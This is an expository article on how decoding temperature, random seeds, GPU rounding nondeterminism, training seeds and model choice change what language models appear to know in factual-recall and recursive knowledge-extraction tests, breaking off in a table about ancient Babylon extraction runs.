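# How Temperature, Random Seeds, Language and Choice of Model Change What a Language Model Appears to Know

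## What it means to extract knowledge from a model, and what a tester can vary

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a large amount of text, which adjusts numbers called weights. Through training, the weights come to hold many facts, such as capitals, birth dates and the founders of companies. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents, are its parametric knowledge. Researchers can't list these facts as they could the entries in a database, so they ask the model questions and record its answers, which depend on how they ask.

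In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash what year Mary Engle Pennington, an American chemist, entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019, but the correct year is 2018. When the researchers switched on thinking, so that the model generated intermediate text before its final answer, it answered correctly. The intermediate text only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not run. The model still answered correctly when they replaced this text with "Let me think." repeated to about the same length, but not when the phrase appeared only once.

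Does Gemini-2.5-Flash know the year? The weights were the same every time. A tester who leaves thinking off will mark the fact as missing, a tester who turns it on will mark it as present, and neither has made a mistake. (A sceptic might add that 2018 is only one year away from 2019, and that the model may simply have guessed better the second time.)

### What counts as knowing

Part of the difficulty is that "knowledge" can mean different things. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to separate encoding a fact from knowing it. One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model *encodes* this fact if it can supply the missing piece when the prompt contains the preceding text from Wikipedia, which is roughly how the fact appeared in training. It *knows* the fact if it can answer questions about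 it without that text, in two wordings and in both directions (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at the Boardwalk).

Each question was answered eight times, and another model graded the answers. A question counts as passed when more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, and as known if it passes four of four. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but with thinking off they did not know between a quarter and a third of the facts.

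Some of that gap could come from the definitions alone. Suppose a model passed each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If encoding a fact means passing at least one of two questions, and knowing it means passing all four of four, the model would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66% of them. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so this example overstates the effect, but a percentage of facts "known" is still hard to interpret without the rule used to count them.

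### Closed-book questions and recursive extraction

Most tests use closed-book questions, which are factual questions a model must answer using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. They descend from the cloze tests in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). That paper turned known facts into fill-in-the-blank statements and checked how highly a model ranked the right word in a fixed vocabulary. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats such a score as a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model, because a model can miss a fact in one wording and complete it in another.

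Closed-book questions are fairly easy to grade because they have reference answers, but a list of them can only reveal knowledge that its writer thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They address it with recursive extraction, asking the model for facts about one entity, then about every entity those facts mention, and so on. The model returns each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Hammurabi, ruled, Babylon). They extracted 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for $3,500, including trial runs. The results included substantial material on art periods and hobbies, which existing knowledge bases do not cover.

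One complete execution of an extraction or a test, under fixed settings, is a run.

### Token probabilities and temperature

In both methods, the model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten.

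Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the conversion. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, write it in terms of the original probabilities. Leaving out their safeguard against division by zero, the new probability of token $x_i$ at temperature $t$ is

$$P(x_i; t) = \frac{\exp(\log P(x_i)/t)}{\sum_j \exp(\log P(x_j)/t)}$$

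This amounts to raising every probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has three candidate answers, each a single token, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives the first column of the table. At temperature 2 the power is 1/2, which means taking the square root of each probability.

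| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The ranking never changes. A stays ahead of B, and B ahead of C, at any temperature above zero, because raising positive numbers to a positive power keeps their order. Temperature only changes how often each candidate comes up. If A is the right answer, going from 0.5 to 2 cuts the model's accuracy on this question from 78% to 47%. If B is right, the same change *raises* accuracy from 20% to 33%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, and software takes the setting to mean greedy decoding, which returns A every time. (In practice even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs, as Anthropic warns in its documentation.)

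Temperature can change the order of answers longer than one token, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a name begins with "John" with probability 0.6 and "Mary" with probability 0.4, that two surnames are equally likely after John, and that only one can follow Mary. Each full name starting with John then has probability 0.3, so the Mary name is the most likely, at 0.4. Greedy decoding picks John first and ends on a less likely name. At temperature 0.5, each John name has a probability of about 0.35 and the Mary name about 0.31, so the order is reversed. In practice, greedy decoding seems to lose little accuracy by missing the most likely answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models and kept the one with the highest overall probability.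 They got 22.3% right on average, against 21.2% for greedy decoding.

*Inside-Out* also defines knowledge in a way that does not depend on any single answer. A scoring method ranks many candidate answers to a question, and knowledge is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. The paper's case study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 tries. When these probabilities were used as scores, the right answer ranked higher in three of eight pairs. The researchers then scored the same candidates with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity on other questions. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first and the right answer higher in all eight pairs. Whether the model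 knows who makes the bus therefore depends partly on which definition of knowledge one prefers, since its activations contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but a user who asks is unlikely to get a right answer.

Fastowski and colleagues instead take the unmodified distribution at temperature 1 as the model's true state of knowledge, and they consider a fact poorly stored if the model gets it right only at temperature 0. If A is the correct answer in the table above, the model would answer correctly every time under greedy decoding but fail four times in ten when sampling at temperature 1.

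### Three things called "seed"

The literature uses "seed" for three separate settings. The sampling seed initializes the random number generator used to draw tokens. Changing it gives new draws from the same probabilities, but should have no effect under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. The training seed fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Only someone who trains the model can vary it, and each new value produces a different model, which may contain somewhat different facts. The seed entity is the person, place or thing from which a recursive extraction starts, and it has nothing to do with randomness.

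Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, the engineer who imagined interlinked documents in 1945, as their seed entity. They called the choice arbitrary and inconsequential, arguing that general knowledge is densely connected. Their extraction reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three, but they did not rerun it from another entity. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested ten seed entities on the narrower topic of ancient Babylon, ranging from King Hammurabi to minor deities. They report high robustness to "seeds", which readers used to machine-learning papers could mistake for a result about random seeds. The study did not vary those.

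### The other choices

A tester also chooses the model, the language of the prompt and the wording of the question. Wording may matter less than one would expect. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's phrasing with natural rewordings, and found no significant difference. The direction of the question did matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question ran in the same order as the source text, and 74% when it ran the other way.

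Testers can easily overlook the number of answers they sample. If B is the right answer in the earlier table, a single answer sampled at temperature 1 is correct 30% of the time, but at least one of ten such answers is correct 97% of the time. The most common answer in a large sample will nearly always be A, which is wrong. So a tester who accepts any correct answer will find the fact in the model, while one who takes a majority vote will not, even though both sampled from the same probabilities.

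The way a tester grades vague answers can change the result. If a question passes when more than half of its answers are right, consider one with four right answers, three wrong ones and one that is right but too vague. Calderon and colleagues leave the vague answer out, so the question passes with four out of seven. Counting it as wrong would give four out of eight, and the question would fail. This choice hardly changed the totals in their data because fewer than 5% of answers were right but too vague, but a test with vaguer questions would have more of them.

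Testers cannot always change the temperature. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, shows a similar error from GPT-5-mini, which accepts only a temperature of 1. A tester who gets an error knows there is a problem. But the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states that for this model the temperature setting "will be ignored". Anyone who compared temperatures 0 and 1 there would unknowingly run the same test twice and conclude that temperature makes no difference.

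### Yield, overlap and truth

An extraction has at least three measurable outcomes, and any of them can change while the others stay the same. Yield is how many entities, triples or other items a run produces. Overlap is whether two runs produce the same items. Truth is whether the items are correct. A model that starts to invent minor Babylonian officials will produce more items, but a smaller share of them will be correct. High overlap doesn't show that the items are correct either, because two runs can make the same mistakes.

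Few studies measure yield, truth and overlap together. Hu and colleagues report yield and truth for a single large run, but not overlap, which requires more than one run. To judge truth, they had another model compare a sample of triples with snippets from web searches. It classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false, so the accuracy of the knowledge base is between 31% and 92%, depending on how many of the plausible triples are counted as true. Giordano and Razniewski measured yield and overlap over many runs and deliberately did not measure truth.

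The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. In Giordano and Razniewski's example, one run returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one exact item out of four distinct ones, so the similarity is 0.25. If the two names for the temple are counted as one item, the similarity rises to two out of three, or 0.67. A low exact-match score can therefore reflect differences in wording as well as real disagreement.

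Jaccard values also make the overlap between runs look smaller than it is. If two runs produce 100 items each and have 50 in common, there are 150 distinct items and the similarity is 0.33, even though half of each run also appears in the other. Giordano and Razniewski found the same value for the entities in their Babylon runs. They describe it as around a third of the elements matching, which understates the agreement.

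That 0.33 is a rerun baseline, the average similarity among ten runs with identical settings. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the average similarity among the new runs was 0.32, so the temperature accounts for almost none of the instability. Without the baseline, 0.32 would suggest that sampling at temperature 1 makes a model's account of Babylon quite unstable. Single items can mislead in the same way. Two of the ten unchanged runs produced the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature of Mesopotamian myth, and the other eight produced none. Someone who compared one of those two runs with a single run at a new temperature and found no triples about the bull would probably have blamed the temperature.

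The same caution applies to Pennington's induction year. A single answer of 2019 with thinking off and a single answer of 2018 with it on would be little evidence that thinking matters if the model sometimes gives each answer with thinking off. Gekhman and colleagues provide better evidence in the main part of their experiment, where they drew 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions with thinking off and another 100 with it on.

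## Running the same test again with nothing changed

A model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one came up 78 times.

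All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a grader would have passed all of them on the birthplace. But the texts kept diverging after that, so a longer test would have compared 80 different accounts of Feynman's life.

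### From a rounding error to a different word

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same thing happens with the other two 4s, and the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from one pair and 8 from the other, and 1008 rounds to 1010. (The exact sum is 1012.)

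A model computes its token scores from a huge number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' prompts together, as a batch, to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) fully occupied. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a GPU that has two processing units. When a prompt is alone, each unit adds one pair of its numbers, and then they combine the results. When four prompts arrive together, each unit takes whole prompts and adds up their numbers from left to right. The four numbers above would add up to 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

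Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences between identical runs to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. It rejects the common explanation that they come from which part of the GPU happens to finish first, because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. When the lab switched to "batch-invariant" operations, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. That is good evidence for its explanation, at least on the server it used.

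Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the most likely token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the texts diverged from there. The gap in the first run was almost six percentage points, so two tokens can swap places even when one run shows a noticeable difference between them.

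### Twelve ways to run one test

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores in a paper that later appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave maths and programming problems to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all under greedy decoding. They tested twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in three number formats. BF16, which most people use, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while FP16 keeps about three and FP32 about seven.

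The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
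| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 must have a gap of at least 17 points between the best and worst. However, AIME'24 has so few problems that each one is worth 3.3 points.

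The two DeepSeek models, which generate reasoning before they answer, were much less stable than the other two models. Across configurations, the length of their answers to an AIME problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 210 and 120 for the others. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in the DeepSeek models' reasoning often have very similar probabilities, and a longer text has more places where such a near-tie can go either way.

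However, answers with different texts can still receive the same grade. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced diverging texts on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Most of the divergences must have left the grade unchanged or caused grade changes that cancelled out across problems. In FP32, the texts diverged on only 2.2% of the problems.

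Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged many answers. With 64 answers per AIME problem, the standard deviation of the same model's score in BF16 fell to 0.37 points across six configurations. The average of 64 sampled answers therefore depended far less on the hardware than one greedy answer did. They recommend either sampling repeatedly and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16.

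None of these problems tested factual recall. Results should vary less between runs on short factual questions, because runs have far fewer chances to diverge in a closed-book answer of a few tokens than in a maths solution of several thousand. Turning thinking on probably removes much of that advantage, since the model then generates more tokens before it answers.

### The facts most likely to flip

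To find out which tokens are vulnerable, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities themselves. They ran multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 50 times per setting on four types of GPU. Each question shared its batch with other randomly chosen questions. They compared the probabilities of the ten leading tokens at each step, stopping where any run diverged. About 90% of these probabilities hardly moved. Those close to 0 or 1 showed negligible variation, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. (The abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9.)

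The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. The difference comes from the step that turns scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first token and its sensitivity to the gap between the scores are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d(z_1-z_2)} = p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, while 0.99 only becomes 0.991.

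This suggests that the facts a model half knows are the ones on which its answers change between runs. Under greedy decoding, these are only the facts for which a right and a wrong answer have almost the same probability. If a token has a probability of about 0.8, its strongest rival has at most about 0.2, so rounding is very unlikely to change which one is chosen. But if a model gave 0.45 to 2018 and 0.44 to 2019 as the year of Mary Engle Pennington's induction, the same greedy test could produce the right year in one run and the wrong year in the next. This is an inference from the probabilities, since Fu and colleagues did not check whether answers changed from right to wrong.

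Long answers can also change between runs even when the model knows the facts well. When a model lists facts about Babylon, for example, two equally suitable words might be almost equally likely at some point, and choosing a different one in each run could lead it to list different facts. This can happen at every entity in recursive extraction, and the next section gives the rerun figures for whole knowledge bases.

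The variation between runs was similar for all the models and GPUs that Fu and colleagues tested, including four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. They conclude that when one model is less stable than another, it is probably because it assigns more mid-range probabilities or writes longer answers. The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues compared batch sizes between 2 and 16 and found more variation in the larger ones, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared sizes between 8 and 32 and found more in the smaller ones.

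### Ten repetitions at higher temperatures

Above temperature 0, the random draws usually matter much more than rounding. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each question in MMLU-Redux ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. MMLU-Redux is a revised version of MMLU with four options per question. A model counted as consistent on a question if it picked the same option at least nine times. The table shows the share of questions on which each model was consistent, and its average accuracy at temperature 0.3.

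| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1 | Accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% |
| qwen2-5-72b-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% |

Overall accuracy shows almost none of this. Llama-3-8B-instruct's accuracy at temperature 1 had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across the ten repetitions, although the model was consistent on only half of the questions.

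Part of the fall in consistency comes from the way temperature changes the candidates' probabilities. In the previous section's example, the three candidates had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At that temperature, the chance that A, the most likely candidate, comes up at least nine times in ten runs is about 5%. At temperature 0.3, A's probability rises to 0.91, and the chance of nine or more rises to about 77%. The lower temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, but the model goes from rarely passing the consistency test to usually passing it.

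Consistency is a poor guide to correctness. llama-3.3-70b was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions at temperature 0.3, and deepseek-llm-7b was less accurate but more consistent than Llama-3-8B. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. The comparison supports that, but the models differ in more than size. The instruct version of Llama-3-8B was much more consistent than the base version, which has the same number of parameters, so training a model to follow instructions probably also concentrates its probabilities.

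### What identical output costs

A tester who runs an open model can remove the rounding differences, at some cost in speed. He's unoptimised prototype took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. More recent estimates vary a great deal:

- Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular program for running models, cut throughput by up to 74%.
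- In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output slowed down the ten others in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56%.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency, using operations written specially for one generation of GPUs.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a faster method. Their system keeps the fast operations but processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of one fixed size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. The order of addition then stays the same however many users there are. The system had 15 to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works badly when the server is nearly empty, because most of the computation is then spent on dummy tokens.

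Turning on a deterministic mode doesn't always make the output deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes offered by vLLM and by SGLang, a similar program, with two implementations of one key operation in each. Three of these four set-ups reproduced every score exactly on Llama 3.1 8B, but none did on Gemma 3 4B. When the batch changed, one vLLM set-up matched in 193 of 296 comparisons with the mode on and 70 with it off. A mismatch means that at least one token's score differed in at least one bit, so many mismatches would never change a word. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but runs more slowly than vLLM does by default.

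For a few thousand short questions, even a run that takes four times as long is practical. Access is the harder limit, because someone who calls a company's model over the internet can't choose the operations it uses.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference hides the probability distribution over answers that a model defines, and they would rather have a stable distribution than identical text. For knowledge tests, this is a fair objection to relying on greedy decoding. If the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44, and one of them is correct, a repeatable greedy test will report the fact as known every time or missing every time, depending on which one it is. The objection is weaker against deterministic computation, which can be combined with sampling so that a tester can draw a hundred different answers and reproduce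 each one. Zhao and colleagues, for example, checked their system at temperature 0.6.

### What a sampling seed guarantees

Reproducing a randomly sampled answer requires the same random numbers, which a sampling seed provides. To pick a token, the software can lay the probabilities end to end, so that token A covers 0 to 0.6, B covers 0.6 to 0.9 and C covers the rest, and then draw a number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.595 gives A. If a different batch size lowers A's probability to 0.59, the same seed still produces 0.595, but that draw now gives B.

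A request can also receive different random numbers if the server assigns them by position in the batch, because the request may change position when someone else's request finishes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by attaching the numbers to the request, but their guarantee of identical output holds only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware and software stay the same.

Even when a fixed seed reproduces an answer exactly, it doesn't show how typical that answer is. On a deterministic system, ten runs with the same seed produce the same answer ten times. To learn how often a model gets a fact right, a tester has to change the seed between runs and record each one.

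Companies increasingly withhold these controls. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI offered a seed setting in 2024 but promised only "mostly consistent" output. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran their two open models with three seeds each but ran GPT-5.2 only once, because OpenAI's interface did not support setting a seed.

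Whether a tester can set the temperature depends on the model and the service used to reach it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that in November 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted temperatures other than the default. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Request and Response* states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. (Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability.) OpenRouter (2026) ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a request that fails on Anthropic's own service because of that setting succeeds on OpenRouter. Open models run on a tester's own machine have none of these restrictions.

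### Different training seeds

All the variation so far comes from asking one model repeatedly. Few people can afford to train a model several times to see what the training seed changes. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this with small models in *PolyPythias*. They trained five sizes of Pythia, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, nine more times each, giving ten models per size including the original. The new seeds changed the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences, but the collection of documents stayed the same.

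Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two of the 410-million-parameter models whose training had been unstable, but the individual answers varied much more. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and SciQ, it ended up at about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, two models with that kappa would choose the same option about 62% of the time.

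Guessing could produce this number even if every seed learned the same facts. Suppose two models know the same half of the answers and guess independently on the rest. They would agree on the half they know and on a quarter of their guesses, which makes 62.5% agreement, or a kappa of exactly 0.5. Models that know partly different facts and guess less could also produce this figure.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, avoid answer options altogether. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the models' next-token probabilities on 4,662 tokens of ordinary text. If two models give token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$, the distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

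$$\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. At the start of training, all models give every token about the same probability, and little changes until about step 16. They then become more alike until about step 256, while they learn how common each word is. Up to about step 2,000 they move apart as they begin to use context, and after that the larger ones slowly become more alike again. The smallest models finish their 143,000 steps about as far apart as they started.

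Models with different seeds ended up agreeing well on common words such as "the", but on infrequent tokens they were further apart than before training. They also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words. The result for infrequent tokens is the most relevant to differences in factual knowledge, because names and places are mostly rare nouns. But many nouns can sensibly follow a phrase like "she bought a", so two models can give them different probabilities without disagreeing about any fact. One of the five 410-million-parameter models was also one of the two that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as unstable.

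So the evidence is consistent with different seeds learning different facts, but neither paper shows it directly. A direct test would put the same closed-book questions, without answer options, to all ten models of one size, several times each, and check whether two seeds differ more than two runs of the same seed. The PolyPythias models are public, so this would take fairly little compute, though the largest has only 410 million parameters and may know too few facts for a clear result. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model by another group, but that group has not released the intermediate models. Outsiders can examine only one training run of each commercial model in most knowledge tests, so they can't tell which of its gaps another seed would have filled.

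## Extracting everything a model knows about ancient Babylon, many times over

Unlike a fixed list of questions, recursive extraction uses the model's answers to choose the next questions, so one missing fact can remove a whole branch of the results. To measure how much the results vary, Giordano and Razniewski ran dozens of extractions of what language models know about ancient Babylon, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

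### From one king to 1,700 names

Each extraction starts from a seed entity, such as King Hammurabi, and repeats the same steps:

1. The program asks the model for all the facts it knows about the entity, as triples.
2. It collects the objects of those triples. From (Hammurabi, ruled, Babylon) it takes "Babylon".
3. It asks the same model which of these objects are named entities that belong to the topic. Dates, web addresses and long phrases stay in the results as plain values, called literals, but lead nowhere.
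4. It puts every new named entity in a queue and goes back to the first step for each one.

The seed entity forms the first layer, the entities in its triples form the second, and so on. The run ends when the queue is empty.

The main prompt tells the model to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It also tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject, or if the subject is not a named entity or is outside the topic. Otherwise, the model should include at least one triple stating what kind of thing the subject is, avoid wordiness, and put each object in its own triple.

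Apart from the restriction to one topic, this procedure comes from Hu and colleagues, who developed it partly by trial and error. Their early extractions drifted into translations and other facts about language, so only named entities go into the queue. Existing software for recognising names struggled with short labels without a surrounding sentence, so they used the model for this too. They added the guidance on how many triples to return because the model otherwise returned about as many for an obscure subject as for Einstein.

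The numbers of facts suggested in the prompt, 10 and 50, seem to have influenced the results. In the large GPT-4o-mini extraction, 860,000 entities had 10 triples and 66,000 had 50, with most of the others close to one of these values. In the Babylon study, seven of ten unchanged runs returned exactly ten triples about Ereshkigal, the goddess of the underworld. Yield therefore depends partly on how many facts the prompt suggests, so a stable yield is weaker evidence of stable knowledge than it might seem.

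### The runs and the measures

Giordano and Razniewski began with ten runs with identical settings for each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. The seed entities were Hammurabi, the character Sheldon Cooper and the index itself. All 30 runs used GPT-4.1-mini with English prompts at temperature 0.

They then varied one setting at a time, for Babylon only. Ten runs each started from a different seed entity, ten each used a different language, and ten used temperature 1. Another twelve runs covered six models, with two runs per model: GPT-4.1-mini, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, and Teuken 7B, a small European model. The OpenAI fees for the whole study were about $80.

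The measure for yield is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. For overlap, they took the Jaccard similarity of every pair of runs in a setting and averaged the results. If $S_i$ is the set of names from run $i$, and there are $n$ runs, the average is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}$$

Two other measures allow for differences in wording. Both rely on an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two names is 1 when their directions are identical. To compare runs $A$ and $B$, the first measure finds each name's closest counterpart in the other run and averages the similarities in both directions:

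$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{b\in B}\cos(a,b)+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\max_{a\in A}\cos(a,b)\right)$$

The second measure is the share of names whose closest counterpart has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, again averaged over both directions.

In the earlier example, one run returns Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another returns Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The yields are 3 and 2, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.2. The Jaccard similarity is 0.25. If the two temple names pass the 0.95 threshold, two of the three names in the first run (66.7%) and both names in the second (100%) have a match, which averages to 83.3%.

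The average cosine similarity in this example is 0.83. Hammurabi contributes 1 and the temple at least 0.95 in both directions, so the similarity between Nebuchadnezzar and its closest counterpart must be only about 0.1.

### Ten runs with nothing changed

The table gives the results for named entities in the unchanged runs. The last row compares runs on deliberately unrelated topics, to show what the measures give when the runs have nothing in common.

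| Topic | Entities per run | Coefficient of variation | Jaccard | Cosine similarity | Matches at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 69.0% |
| Unrelated topics | – | – | 0 | 0.44 | 0% |

Every run on a topic produced about the same number of names, but the names varied considerably. Agreement looks highest when measured by cosine similarity, which averages 0.89, but even unrelated topics score 0.44, so runs with that average can still differ substantially.

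Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", but their figures only partly support this. A Jaccard similarity of 0.33 means that about half of each run's names appear letter for letter in the other run. These exact matches also count as matches at the 0.95 threshold, so allowing for differences in wording raises agreement only from about 50% to 58%. For the DAX 40, the same calculation gives a rise from about 68% to 69%.

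A direct comparison of the first two Babylon runs supports the same conclusion. Of the 1,060 names in the first run that did not appear exactly in the second, only 152 had a match at the 0.95 threshold. The other 908 were either missing from the second run or written too differently to match.

To find out why, Giordano and Razniewski traced 20 names that were in the first run but had no exact match in the second:

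| Reason | Names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The second run never reached the entity that had led to the name | 10 | Yahweh |
| It reached such an entity, but got no triple leading to the name | 3 | Humbaba |
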